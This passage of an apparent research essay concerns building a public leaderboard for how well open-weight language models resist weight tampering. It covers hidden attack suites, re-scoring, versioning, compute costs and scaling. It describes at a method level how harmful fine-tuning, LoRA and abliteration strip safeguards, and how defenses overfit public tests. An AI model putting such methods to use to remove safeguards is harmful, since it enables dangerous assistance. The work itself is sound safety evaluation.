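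The strongest part of the study used secret attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the team members who belonged to the institute had access to these attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the secret attacks on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, but pruning and benign fine-tuning still gave useful predictions.

These results support using strong fine-tuning attacks to estimate how badly a model might do against unknown prompts. They are much weaker evidence about unknown weight attacks, which matter more for a leaderboard of tamper resistance. The secret attacks worked through the model's input, and even the harmful fine-tuning attacks differed considerably in their results. The 65 models are also closely related, since all of them came from the same Llama model and most were successive checkpoints from the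 same eight training runs.

A tester who used only short fine-tuning attacks would have greatly overestimated TAR's resistance to longer ones. Che and colleagues ran nine fine-tuning attacks of at most 16 steps each, and only one raised a TAR model's accuracy by more than 10 points. Qi and colleagues used attacks of up to 1,000 steps and raised a TAR model's accuracy above 60%.

Che and colleagues measured these correlations on defenses whose developers had not tried to beat this suite. Once a leaderboard rewards good scores on certain attacks, developers may find ways to improve those scores without improving resistance to other attacks, which would weaken the correlations.

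A different argument for a modest suite appears in a comment under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the comment, attackers have a much larger advantage in fine-tuning than in writing jailbreak prompts. A little effort brings them large returns, and developers find it much harder to patch individual attacks. If this is right, even a few basic variations will expose a weak defense, and developers will gain little from studying the suite.

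The experiment described in the post fits this argument. The researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then tested it on other, independent facts. None of the methods came close to halving the model's accuracy on those other facts after retraining, so a single simple test revealed weaknesses in all of them. According to a later correction to the post, retraining no longer recovered the facts in one of the four datasets, a set of random birthdays, once the researchers fixed an error in it, but the other results still held.

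TamperBench's results also fit the argument, since all 21 models in its main experiment failed badly. But Tamirisa and colleagues patched an individual attack, and the patch also helped against others. The same commenter expected that TAR could be adapted to resist LoRA as well, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that patching is so difficult. The argument is most convincing for today's defenses. Maintainers have little reason to worry about overfitting while nearly every entry fails, because a failure counts whether or not the developer had studied the attack, but the problem becomes serious when entries begin to pass.

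### Keeping some attacks secret

Maintainers could hold some attacks back and run them only on submitted models. In the earlier example, 5 robust defenses and 9.5 others passed the public suite. If one in ten of those others also passed the hidden attacks, an average of 0.95 would remain, and about 84% of the defenses that passed both tests would be robust. This works only if the hidden attacks fail for different reasons than the public ones. If the two sets are closely similar, the same quirks of a defense will defeat both, and only about a third of the defenses that pass both tests will be robust.

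The hidden attacks should therefore differ from the public ones in several ways, including the data, the settings and the method of changing the weights. They can be simple, since RepNoise failed when the harmful questions changed and TAR failed against LoRA, a standard technique. Adding hidden test questions would take little effort, but it would not reveal a defense that depends on the details of training.

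Hidden attacks protect less against overfitting as developers receive more scores, because the winner's curse applies to defenses too. If a team submits 20 equally good variants, and the hidden score has the same measurement error as in the earlier example, the best-scoring variant will look about 0.056 better than it is. By choosing that variant, the team selects on the hidden attacks without seeing them. Maintainers could limit each team to a few submissions and report only whether a model passed. They would also have to keep the hidden attacks from anyone who develops an entry, much as Che and colleagues kept the institute's attacks from part of their own team.

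Outsiders also cannot check a secret test. A developer whose defense fails may suspect a mistake in the attack, and such mistakes do happen, as the errors in the RepNoise test code show. Maintainers could publish a hash of the attack program beforehand and release the program when they retire the attack, so that anyone could confirm it was the same program and repeat the test. Before the release, an independent reviewer could inspect it in confidence.

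### Adaptive tests and warning signs

A leaderboard could also require developers to submit their own adaptive tests, which some already run. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a defense that trains against simulated attacks, and tests it with four categories of adaptive attack, including changes to the training settings and the loss. Such tests are worth requiring because they can expose a bad defense early. But all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke came from the research community that had tried hardest to make adaptive testing normal, so a defense should not rank higher because its own developer failed to break it.

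Having outsiders attack the leading entries would be more useful. Few people will do this for every model, as RobustML showed, but a leaderboard needs such attacks mainly on the models near the top. The maintainers could pay for attacks or reward successful ones, and rank each entry by the worst result anyone has demonstrated against it. Developers would then have less reason to tune a defense to the automatic suite alone.

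Warning signs can help decide which defenses to examine more closely. RobustBench flags models on which a black-box attack beats attacks with more information, and the work of Tramèr and colleagues suggests other signs. One defense, Mixup Inference, blends each picture with others before classifying it. Its inventors' adaptive attack left accuracy at roughly 57%, compared with 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defense. An attack that takes the defense into account should normally do much better than one that doesn't, so the small difference suggested that the adaptive attack was badly designed. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% for the model without the defense.

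For weight tampering, the maintainers could save the settings that worked best on the undefended model and try them on the defended one. If the 40-trial search finds nothing stronger, it may not be adapting to the defense. They could also flag an entry if its benefit shrinks sharply when they change one component of the attack, as Li and colleagues did, or if a longer attack does less harm than a shorter one. Flags would show which entries most need an adaptive attack, but neither a flag nor its absence would prove how strong a defense is.

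### A minimum hurdle

Tramèr and colleagues recommend treating tests with existing attacks as a "useful sanity check" and concentrating on adaptive attacks. They still want developers to report the simple tests, which show whether simple methods are enough to break a defense. A standard suite can serve the same purpose for tamper resistance. If an attack in the suite makes a model harmful and leaves its abilities intact, the defense has failed against that attacker, however the developer designed it. If no attack succeeds, that is much weaker evidence that the defense works, and more computation cannot turn it into a guarantee. Casper and colleagues note that testing tampering attacks exhaustively would take a prohibitive amount of computing.

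The leaderboard's wording should reflect this difference. A passing entry could say "no successful attack in 320 training runs", with separate lines for the hidden attacks and for any adaptive attacks by outsiders. It should not say "tamper-resistant", which readers could take as a guarantee. Before releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, a developer should still have someone outside the team design an attack for that model.

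## Adding new attacks and re-scoring old entries

Researchers will keep finding new ways to tamper with models, and a suite that omits these attacks will increasingly overstate how well its entries resist tampering. But when the maintainers add an attack, old scores aren't comparable with new ones until the maintainers have run that attack on every existing entry.

### How a new attack changes a ranking

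Suppose two attacks on a model reach harmfulness scores of 0.80 and 0.60, for an average of 0.70. If the maintainers then add a weak attack that reaches only 0.10, the average drops to (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.50, while the worst-case score stays at 0.80. The lower average makes the model look safer, although an attacker can still do everything they could before.

In general, if n attacks have an average of m, a new attack with result h changes the average by

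(h − m) / (n + 1),

so the average falls whenever the new attack is weaker than the old ones were on average. The worst case becomes the larger of its old value and h, which cannot be lower than before.

A ranking by worst case can still reverse, as in this example:

| Entry | Worst case before | New attack | Worst case after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

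B now leads, although it is no safer than before. If someone had designed the attack for A and run it only on A, B would lead even if the same attack could have reached 0.95 on B. Ranking entries by their worst demonstrated result therefore penalizes the ones that attract the most attention. To limit this, when an outside attack succeeds, the maintainers should also run it on the neighboring entries.

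Worst-case scores can improve if the maintainers change a rule. Under a stricter utility limit, some attacks that used to count as successes no longer do. Switching to a new grader or fixing a bug in an attack's code can raise or lower scores.

Each added attack also makes a lucky measurement more likely during the search. With the measurement error assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 0.03) and 40 trials per attack, going from eight attacks to nine raises the expected excess by about 0.001. Doubling the suite raises it by about 0.006, and both increases are too small to explain a jump like A's.

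### What re-scoring costs

TamperBench's main experiment took 6,720 training runs for its searched attacks. Each new searched attack would add 40 × 21 = 840.

The compute needed to re-score old entries grows with the number of entries. On a leaderboard with 98 models, like RobustBench's for CIFAR-10, testing every model with a new attack would take 3,920 training runs, about as many as testing 12 new entries against all eight existing attacks. Some attacks, such as the embedding attack, also take several times as much compute per trial.

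Hossain and colleagues ran their experiments on a Center for AI Safety cluster and do not report how many GPU-hours they used, but their published settings allow a rough upper estimate for training. The longest trials had 1,024 steps of 16 examples each. If an example averages 300 tokens, that makes 4.9 million tokens, or about 2.4 × 10^17 operations for a model with 8 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning ran at about 3.7 × 10^17 operations per GPU per hour, so such a trial would take a little under 40 minutes on one of their GPUs.

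At that rate, 840 trials would take about 530 GPU-hours, or $1,600 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Training would probably take less time than this, because many trials are shorter and ten of the 21 models have 4 billion parameters or fewer. However, the estimate leaves out generating and grading answers after each trial. A funded project could afford this a few times a year, but volunteers with a $2-a-month storage plan could not.

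### Cheaper ways to re-score

If only the grader changes, maintainers don't have to train anything. TamperBench runs each test in three stages. It generates the model's answers, scores each answer, and combines the scores. Generating the answers usually takes the most time, and the toolkit saves them. Maintainers who keep these files can regrade every entry with the new grader and see how much of any change in the ranking comes from it.

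A new attack requires new training, but the maintainers may not need to run it on every entry to find the new leader. Adding an attack cannot lower an entry's worst-case score, so the old score is the lowest the new one can be. The maintainers can start with the entry that has the lowest score, run the new attack on it and update its position. If another entry now has the lowest score, they test that one next. They can stop once they have run the new attack on the entry in first place.

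Suppose the example above has two more entries, C at 0.85 and D at 0.88. The maintainers test A, which rises to 0.90, and then B, which stays at 0.78. Neither C nor D can score below 0.85, so the maintainers know that B is first after two tests instead of four. Since the scores contain errors, they should also test any entry whose old score is very close to the leader's.

They can save more by running the strongest attacks first and stopping when a model has clearly failed. In TamperBench, with a failure threshold of 0.70, the competing-objectives attack alone would have settled the 14 models on which it was the strongest within 40 trials each. Even if the other seven models had needed all 320 trials, the total would have been

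14 × 40 + 7 × 320 = 2,800

instead of 6,720.

AutoAttack can skip images that have already fooled the classifier without affecting its result. But a model's harmfulness is a matter of degree, and a search that stops at a harmfulness score of 0.71 might have reached 0.90. The leaderboard would have to list that model as "at least 0.71" and could not rank it against other failures. Its cost-to-recover curve would also be incomplete. Stopping early makes most sense for entries far from the top, where readers care less about the exact order.

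A third saving comes from reusing settings, since TamperBench can run a fixed list of them instead of a search. The maintainers could find the five settings that work best for a new attack on undefended models and try only those on the 21 entries, which would take 105 runs. If any of them raises an entry's worst-case score, the increase is real and the entry needs a full search. If none does, breaking the defense may just require different settings, as it did for TAR. The maintainers should therefore use these quick tests to decide which entries to search first, not to assign scores.

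### AutoAE's rule for building a suite

A suite that only ever grows will come to include attacks that do much the same work. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, present AutoAE, a program that decides which attacks on image classifiers to combine. It starts with an empty suite and a pool of candidate attacks, each of which can run for different numbers of iterations. In each round, it adds the attack a and the number of iterations t with the highest value of

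[Q(suite with a added for t iterations) − Q(suite)] / t,

where Q is the share of pictures on which at least one attack in the suite succeeds. AutoAE stops when no candidate would succeed on any more pictures, or when the next choice would exceed a limit on the total number of iterations. If the finished suite contains the same attack twice, it keeps only the longer run.

The rule selects attacks by how many new successes they add per iteration, not by how strong they are alone. Suppose that on 100 pictures, attack X succeeds on 50 in 100 iterations, Y on 45 in 50 iterations, and Z on 20 in 50 iterations. Y joins first because it covers 0.9 pictures per iteration, compared with 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Z. If Y already covers 40 of X's pictures, X would add only 10, or 0.1 per iteration. If Y covers none of Z's pictures, Z would still add 0.4 per iteration, so it joins second even though it is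 the weakest of the three.

An attack can never add more to a suite than it would have added to part of that suite, because each picture counts only once. Liu and colleagues use this property to prove that AutoAE's suite reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same number of iterations. The proof applies only to the classifier and pictures used to build the suite, so the bound may not hold for other defenses.

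To test how well the suites transfer to other models, Liu and colleagues built them on older models that ranked only 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. They first ran each candidate attack on 5,000 pictures and stored the results, so AutoAE could calculate the value of every combination. AutoAE chose four attacks for the kind of budget described earlier and three for a budget that limits the overall size of the change to a picture. The researchers then ran these suites unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench models. The suites did at least as well as AutoAttack and a competing automatic method on 44 of the models, and lowered the best known robust accuracy on 29.

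These improvements lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in 22 of the 29 cases and by more than 1 point in only two (1.44 and 3.28). The new results would have swapped only two pairs of neighboring models in the lists that Liu and colleagues tested. A better suite may therefore hardly affect the ranking when the existing one is already strong.

Liu and colleagues also built a suite specifically for the leading CIFAR-10 model. Its robust accuracy was 46.3% under this suite, compared with 66.53% under their general suite. Both suites drew on the same candidate attacks, so it would be surprising if a new combination made a difference of 20 points, and the 46.3% figure needs confirmation.

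### Whether the rule suits weight attacks

AutoAE's rule needs some changes before it can select weight attacks. Because a tamperer produces a single model, the defended models would have to take the place of the pictures. If H(a, j) is the harmfulness that attack a reaches on defended model j within the utility limit, the quantity to increase could be

F(S) = average over the models j of [max H(a, j) over all attacks a in suite S].

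F has diminishing gains, like Q, so the 63% guarantee would also hold for the models used to build the suite. TamperBench's results already include hundreds of trials per model at six lengths. Its developers could apply the rule to these results without further training, but they would first have to retest the best trials so that the rule didn't select attacks that scored well by luck.

TamperBench has too few models to learn from. It has 21, six of which are Llama-3-8B-Instruct or defended versions of it, whereas AutoAE had 5,000 pictures. Liu and colleagues also say their method may do badly when the candidates are too similar or when the defense is too weak to distinguish a good suite from a bad one. Both conditions apply here, because TamperBench's six harmful weight attacks use the same collection of requests and all 21 models fail. Once the competing objectives attack was in the suite,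 most other attacks would add very little, so the rule would select a suite too small for testing future defenses.

An attack that adds nothing against current defenses may be the only one that works against a future defense. For example, LoRA works about as well as full fine-tuning on undefended models, so the rule might have excluded one of them. If it had excluded LoRA, the suite would have missed one of TAR's main weaknesses.

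Dividing by t also favors short attacks. If an attack raises harmfulness from 0 to 0.50 in 16 steps and to 0.80 in 512, the short version gains 0.031 per step and the long one only 0.0016. This is useful for drawing the early part of a cost-to-recover curve, but the worst-case score needs the long version as well. The rule is probably best used to choose what order to run attacks in and to flag likely duplicates, and people should still decide which attacks to keep.

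### Two ways of handling change

RobustBench has used the same suite, AutoAttack, since 2020 and records stronger results in its "best known" column. AutoAE's suites seem to come close to meeting the maintainers' condition for replacing AutoAttack, but there is a good case for keeping it, because readers can compare a score from 2020 with one from 2024. A new suite would have made those scores no longer comparable, for improvements that are mostly below 0.1 points.

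This arrangement is weak because it depends on someone reporting the stronger results. Liu and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and found a lower accuracy than AutoAttack had for all of them. In April 2026, RobustBench's two columns differed for only 16 of the 98 models on that leaderboard. Unless some of the 20 models have since left the list, the "best known" column must be missing at least four published results. Croce and colleagues provide a form for reporting such results, but the maintainers would also have to search the literature to find those that nobody reports.

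For the KDD version of TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues allowed longer training and removed the harmless examples from jailbreak-tuning. They also increased the training data for the harmful LoRA attack from 64 examples to 1,350 and the number of questions measuring general ability from 140 to 560. These changes were mostly improvements, but the paper kept its title and the scores have no version number.

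It is therefore hard to tell which change made Triplet lose its lead. Testing three of the changes separately, with one attack on Triplet and on the same model without the defense, would take 3 × 2 × 40 = 240 runs, fewer than a single new entry requires. In July 2026, after the revised paper had appeared, the profile page *Saad Hossain* on the website of FAR.AI, a research organization that helped to build TamperBench, still described Triplet as the strongest defense of its kind.

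### Who could run the leaderboard

As of late 2026, there does not seem to be a hosted leaderboard for tamper resistance with regular updates and a way to submit models. TamperBench's public code repository, maintained by Hossain and colleagues, contains the toolkit and a fixed chart of results. Dahlgren and Muhamed have also released the code for TamperTest.

Much of the software for a leaderboard already exists. To add an attack to TamperBench, a researcher writes a short program that loads a model, changes it and saves the result. The toolkit can then search the attack's settings and test the tampered models in the usual way. A leaderboard still needs an organization that will pay for the computing and keep running the tests for years.

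TamperBench comes from the Critical ML Lab at the University of Waterloo, FAR.AI and several other institutions. A Canadian government research grant and a university endowment supported the work, and the Center for AI Safety provided computing power. Hossain and colleagues plan to add more defenses and tests and to invite contributions from other researchers, but a research grant for building a toolkit does not guarantee funding to maintain a public service.

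FAR.AI runs a leaderboard for jailbreaks, a related problem that doesn't involve changing a model's weights. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on July 29, ranks four frontier models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI has now worked on both a tampering toolkit and a hosted leaderboard, so it is an obvious candidate to combine them.

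Any maintainer from this field is likely to have a stake in some entries. Two of TamperBench's developers, Samuel Simko and Zhijing Jin, also helped invent Triplet, and a third, Stephen Casper, helped invent LAT. This evidently did not stop the team from publishing worse results for Triplet in the revised paper. On a permanent leaderboard, however, people not involved in a defense should run its tests and decide any disputes about them.

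### Rules for versions

The maintainers could number the suite's versions to show what kind of change was made. Adding an attack would turn version 1.0 into 1.1, and within the 1.x series worst-case scores could only stay the same or get worse, apart from measurement error. Changing the grader, the utility limit, the search ranges or the number of trials would start version 2.0, whose scores could be better or worse than before. Scores from earlier versions would stay on the website unchanged, labeled with their version number.

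A separate column would show the worst result that anyone has demonstrated under the current rules, including results from outside attacks. The maintainers could update it at any time, without waiting for a new version. Some rows might look like this:

| Entry | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.74 | not tested | at least 0.74 |

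The maintainers have no copy of E's weights, so they cannot run the new attack on it. If they ranked every entry by its latest score, E would come first only because it had not been tested against that attack. The current ranking should include only entries tested against the whole current suite, with the others listed below.

If maintainers raise the number of trials per attack from 40 to 80, they have to give the old entries 40 more trials per attack to keep search budgets equal. They should also repeat some of the old attacks on two or three old entries with each release. If these scores change by more than the usual error, an update to the training software has probably affected the results.

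The main requirement for adding a new attack to the suite should be that it does clearly more harm to at least one defended model than the existing suite does, or does the same harm with far fewer resources. It need not be strong on average. Abliteration, for example, did little against TAR but broke SEAM, which is reason enough to include it.

The maintainers have to make sure such a success isn't due to chance. Suppose a proposed attack is exactly as strong as the best existing one on all 21 models, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2 ≈ 0.042. The new attack would appear at least 0.06 stronger on about 8% of the models, or 1.7 of the 21. If the maintainers repeat both measurements with new seeds and questions and require the same margin again, the expected number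 of false successes drops to about 0.13.

The maintainers will sometimes have to remove attacks from the suite as well. If an attack has become redundant, they can stop running it on new entries, but they should then start a new main version because the suite has changed. The attack's existing results remain valid and should still count in the "best known" column. If the attack contained an error that made models look more harmful than they were, the maintainers should withdraw its results, publish the reason and recalculate the affected scores.

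The maintainers can run new attacks on old entries and re-score them only if they keep the original checkpoints. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 entries would need only 1.6 terabytes. Keeping the weights of all 320 tampered models for a single entry would take another 5 terabytes. For most trials, saving the settings, the seed and the model's answers is enough. The maintainers should keep the weights of the few most harmful tampered models in restricted storage, so that they can test them again when a grader or a rule changes.

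## Whether rankings on small models carry over to larger models and other families

Most tests of tamper resistance use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion. The developer of a large model would want to know whether it is as easy to tamper with as a small one, whether a defense that protects a small model would also protect the large one, and whether the best defense at one size is still the best at another. Researchers have reasonable evidence on how vulnerable large undefended models are, but much less on how well defenses carry over from small models to large ones.

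### Why tests stop at 8 billion parameters

The main obstacle to testing larger models is memory. In a common setup, full fine-tuning with the AdamW optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program stores gradients and running averages as well as the parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion needs about 1,120 gigabytes, which is more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight H100 GPUs.

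Training a defense can take even more memory. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, the paper on PATCHER, reports that ordinary safety training used 35 gigabytes and TAR used 71, apparently on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When PATCHER's developers tried to retrain TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they ran out of memory and used the released checkpoint instead.

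LoRA makes attacks on larger models practical, but not easy. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate that their toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on eight H100s. To fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, they had to write separate code and store the parameters at lower precision, and they could not get abliteration to work on it.

### Larger models without added defenses

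Hossain and colleagues ran two of TamperBench's attacks on larger models. Harmful LoRA fine-tuning raised the StrongREJECT score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and to 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Of the larger models, they tried the competing-objectives attack only on Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.88, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3-8B.

These results show that size alone did not protect the two models, but not that larger models are easier to tamper with. The searches on the large models used 30 trials and 64 harmful examples, while the main suite used 40 trials and 1,350 examples from a different collection. The paper does not specify which setup produced the 8-billion-parameter scores. None of the large models had an added defense.

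Dombrowski and colleagues covered a wider range of model sizes. The table shows their estimate of how much real help each model could give in biology (compliance rate times WMDP accuracy), calculated from their published figures.

| Llama 3 model | Safeguards intact | After harmful fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
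| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | not tested |

Fine-tuning on only 51 harmful examples was enough to remove the safeguards at every model size. Removing them barely changed the models' knowledge of biology, so the larger models were more dangerous afterward partly because they had more of that knowledge to begin with. After fine-tuning, WMDP accuracy was 57% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest.

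Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the "safety gap", the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, widens as models grow. The overall trend supports this, but the gap after harmful fine-tuning shrank from 0.53 at 8 billion parameters to 0.49 at 70 billion, because the 70-billion-parameter model already complied with 18% of the requests with its safeguards intact. The danger after fine-tuning rose more steadily. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 0.23 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.78 at 32 billion, then leveled off at 0.77 at 72 billion.

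A small model and a large one with the same StrongREJECT score can pose very different risks, because the small one may lack the knowledge to give much help with a harmful task.

### Why small models can look safer

In TamperBench, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average score of 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The smaller model scored lower mainly because it wrote worse answers, not because it was more resistant. It refused 12% of the time, about as often as the larger model (10%).

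StrongREJECT's formula makes it possible to separate the two effects. If r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the grader rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) an answer is from 1 to 5, the score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

If the smaller model had refused only 10% of the time, with answers of the same quality, it would have scored about 0.78. Refusals therefore explain roughly 0.02 of the 0.08 difference, and answer quality explains the rest.

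The utility limit may add to this problem. After harmful fine-tuning, the rated quality of answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 0.80 to 0.58 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.97 to 0.92 for the 405-billion-parameter model. If larger models generally lose less ability during an attack, a 10% limit will rule out more attacks on small models and make them look more resistant. However, Dombrowski and colleagues did not select attacks under such a limit, and a search might find settings that damage the small models less.

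Besides testing each model without its defense, maintainers can reduce the confusion by publishing refusal rates next to overall scores. After malicious attacks, the released TAR checkpoint had a refusal rate of 38%, compared with 10% for the undefended model. This suggests that TAR's lower score came partly from refusals that survived the attacks, not only from damage to the model. The rate was between 9% and 13% with Triplet, LAT and representation rerouting.

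### Differences between model families

After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their base models, but post-trained Llama 3 models were generally more harmful than theirs. The table shows the average scores that TamperBench's second grader, a fine-tuned model, gave under malicious attacks. The main grader's scores followed the same overall pattern.

| Family and size | Base model | Post-trained model | Difference |
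|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

Results from Llama models alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about Qwen3. The effect was also much larger in the 1-billion-parameter Llama models than at 8 billion parameters.

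The causes differ too. At 4 billion parameters, the post-trained Qwen3 model refused 15% of harmful requests after tampering, compared with 9% for the base model, and this gap accounts for about two thirds of the difference in the main grader's scores. At 8 billion parameters, the two Llama models refused equally often, and the post-trained one wrote slightly better answers. Hossain and colleagues also read ten answers from several of the models and found that the Llama base models often continued the user's text instead of answering it, which makes an answer less useful but is not a safeguard.

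*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors and finds that the newer models are not consistently harder to tamper with.

### Whether a defense keeps its effect

A defense can lose its effect on a different model of the same size. The rebuilt TAR, for example, helped slightly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but not on the Llama-3-8B base model or Qwen3-8B. Leaderboard results for one model therefore may not hold for another, even within the same family.

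The PATCHER paper compares its defense with ordinary safety training on three models of different sizes, using the same fine-tuning attack each time. The table gives the share of harmful requests from the AdvBench collection that drew a fully harmful answer after the attack.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0% | 18.2% | 37.8 | 68% |
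| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 33.1% | 23.1 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.7% | 56.4% | 34.3 | 38% |

PATCHER reduced the share of requests that succeeded by nearly as many percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter model as on the smallest one, but the relative reduction was little more than half as large. More than half of the requests still succeeded against the largest model. Each model comes from a different family or generation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

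Kuo and colleagues tested only Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Against abliteration, SEAM lowered the share of harmful answers by 30, 18 and 12 points, so its benefit shrank as the models grew. TAR lowered it by 52, 37 and 59 points, with no clear trend. The full search tried 48 configurations on the smallest model and 96 on the largest, which could account for part of the change.

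TAR's side effects were smaller on larger models. Kuo and colleagues scored how closely each model's answers to ordinary instructions matched reference answers. TAR reduced this score by 6.1 points at 1 billion parameters, 3.7 at 3 billion and 2.7 at 8 billion. A defense that looks too damaging on a small model might therefore be acceptable on a larger one.

Data filtering may scale differently from other defenses. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, but their largest model had only about 1 billion parameters, and the trend could change well before 100 billion.

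### Whether the order of defenses stays the same

A leaderboard could be useful even if the scores themselves changed with size, as long as the order of the defenses stayed the same. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If n defenses are ranked at two sizes, and d is the difference between a defense's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)].

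The rank correlation between two orders is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated.

For example, these are the ranks of the PATCHER paper's five methods on AdvBench, where 1 means the fewest harmful answers.

| Method | Rank at 1.5 billion parameters | Rank at 8 billion | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATCHER | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary safety training | 2 | 4 | 4 |
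| Booster | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Vaccine | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| TAR | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Two other collections of harmful requests gave correlations of 0.3 and 1.0 for the same ten models. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation of 0.3 or higher would occur about a third of the time, so 0.3 is weak evidence that they are related.

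TAR causes most of the disagreement. Without it, both correlations of 0.3 rise to 0.8. The PATCHER paper trained its small TAR model on a reduced budget but used TAR's own released checkpoint for the large one, so the two were not trained in the same way. It trained every method itself for the 1.5-billion and 4-billion-parameter models, and the three correlations between those sizes were 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9.

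On the 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary safety training, Booster and Vaccine scored so close together that their order could easily change if someone repeated the test. Their scores ranged from 88.4% to 92.8%, with standard deviations of up to 2.8 points over five runs.

To see how much this matters, suppose that two defenses have true harmfulness scores of 0.84 and 0.85 at both sizes, and that each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.03, as assumed earlier. A single test then puts them in the right order 59% of the time. The tests at the two sizes agree with each other only

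0.59² + 0.41² ≈ 52%

of the time, although the true order never changes. If the true scores were 0.10 apart, the tests would agree 98% of the time. Most of TamperBench's rebuilt defenses scored about the same as the undefended model, so comparing their order on two models would reveal very little.

A single outlier can make rankings seem to agree more than they do. If one of five defenses is clearly the best at both sizes and the other four are tied, so that chance decides their order, the expected correlation is 0.5. That correlation comes entirely from the best defense, though it could be read as moderate agreement about all five.

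Kuo and colleagues report more encouraging results. When each model was judged by the attack that worked best against it, TAR ranked first, SEAM second and the undefended model last on all three sizes of Llama and on small Qwen and Gemma models. Under single attacks, SEAM and TAR sometimes changed places. Worst-case rankings may therefore carry over better than rankings based on one attack, but three entries are too few to be sure. The gap between SEAM and TAR on Gemma was also only 4 points, while two of the paper's tables differ by up to 15 points in their values for SEAM on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model under the same attack.

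Differences between tests may matter as much as differences in model size. Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models on partly harmful data, and Vaccine lowered the share of harmful answers to BeaverTails questions from 77% to 57%. In the PATCHER paper, which also used partly harmful data and a Llama model of that size, Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training, with a share of 57% compared with 48%. The two tests used different starting models, harmless data and graders.

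### A study that could settle the question

A better study would apply each of about 20 defenses to models of roughly 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters from a single family. Twenty is a reasonable minimum because with 10 defenses, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.95, while with 20 the range would narrow to about 0.55 to 0.9. The defenses should differ clearly in strength. They could include several versions of one method, such as TAR with different weights on tamper resistance, as long as the researchers don't count these as fully independent.

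Researchers should train every defense twice at each model size, with different seeds. The agreement between the two sets of runs shows how reproducible the ranking is at a fixed size. If they correlate at only 0.7, a correlation of 0.65 between sizes would mean that the ranking carries over about as well as this test can measure. Researchers should rank defenses by how much they improve on the undefended model. They should also rank them by how much compute an attacker needs to recover the harmful capability, in case most of the worst-case scores are close together.

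Testers would need to search for attack settings separately at each model size. For harmful fine-tuning, Dombrowski and colleagues used lower learning rates on the largest Llama models than on the smaller ones, but higher rates on the larger Qwen2.5 models. Reusing settings from small models could therefore make a large model look safer than it is.

Including the undefended model, there would be 42 models at each size. Running three attacks on each model, with 40 trials per attack, would take 5,040 training runs per size. The table uses the earlier estimates for the longest trials and the assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

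| Model size | GPU-hours per trial | Total GPU-hours | Cost |
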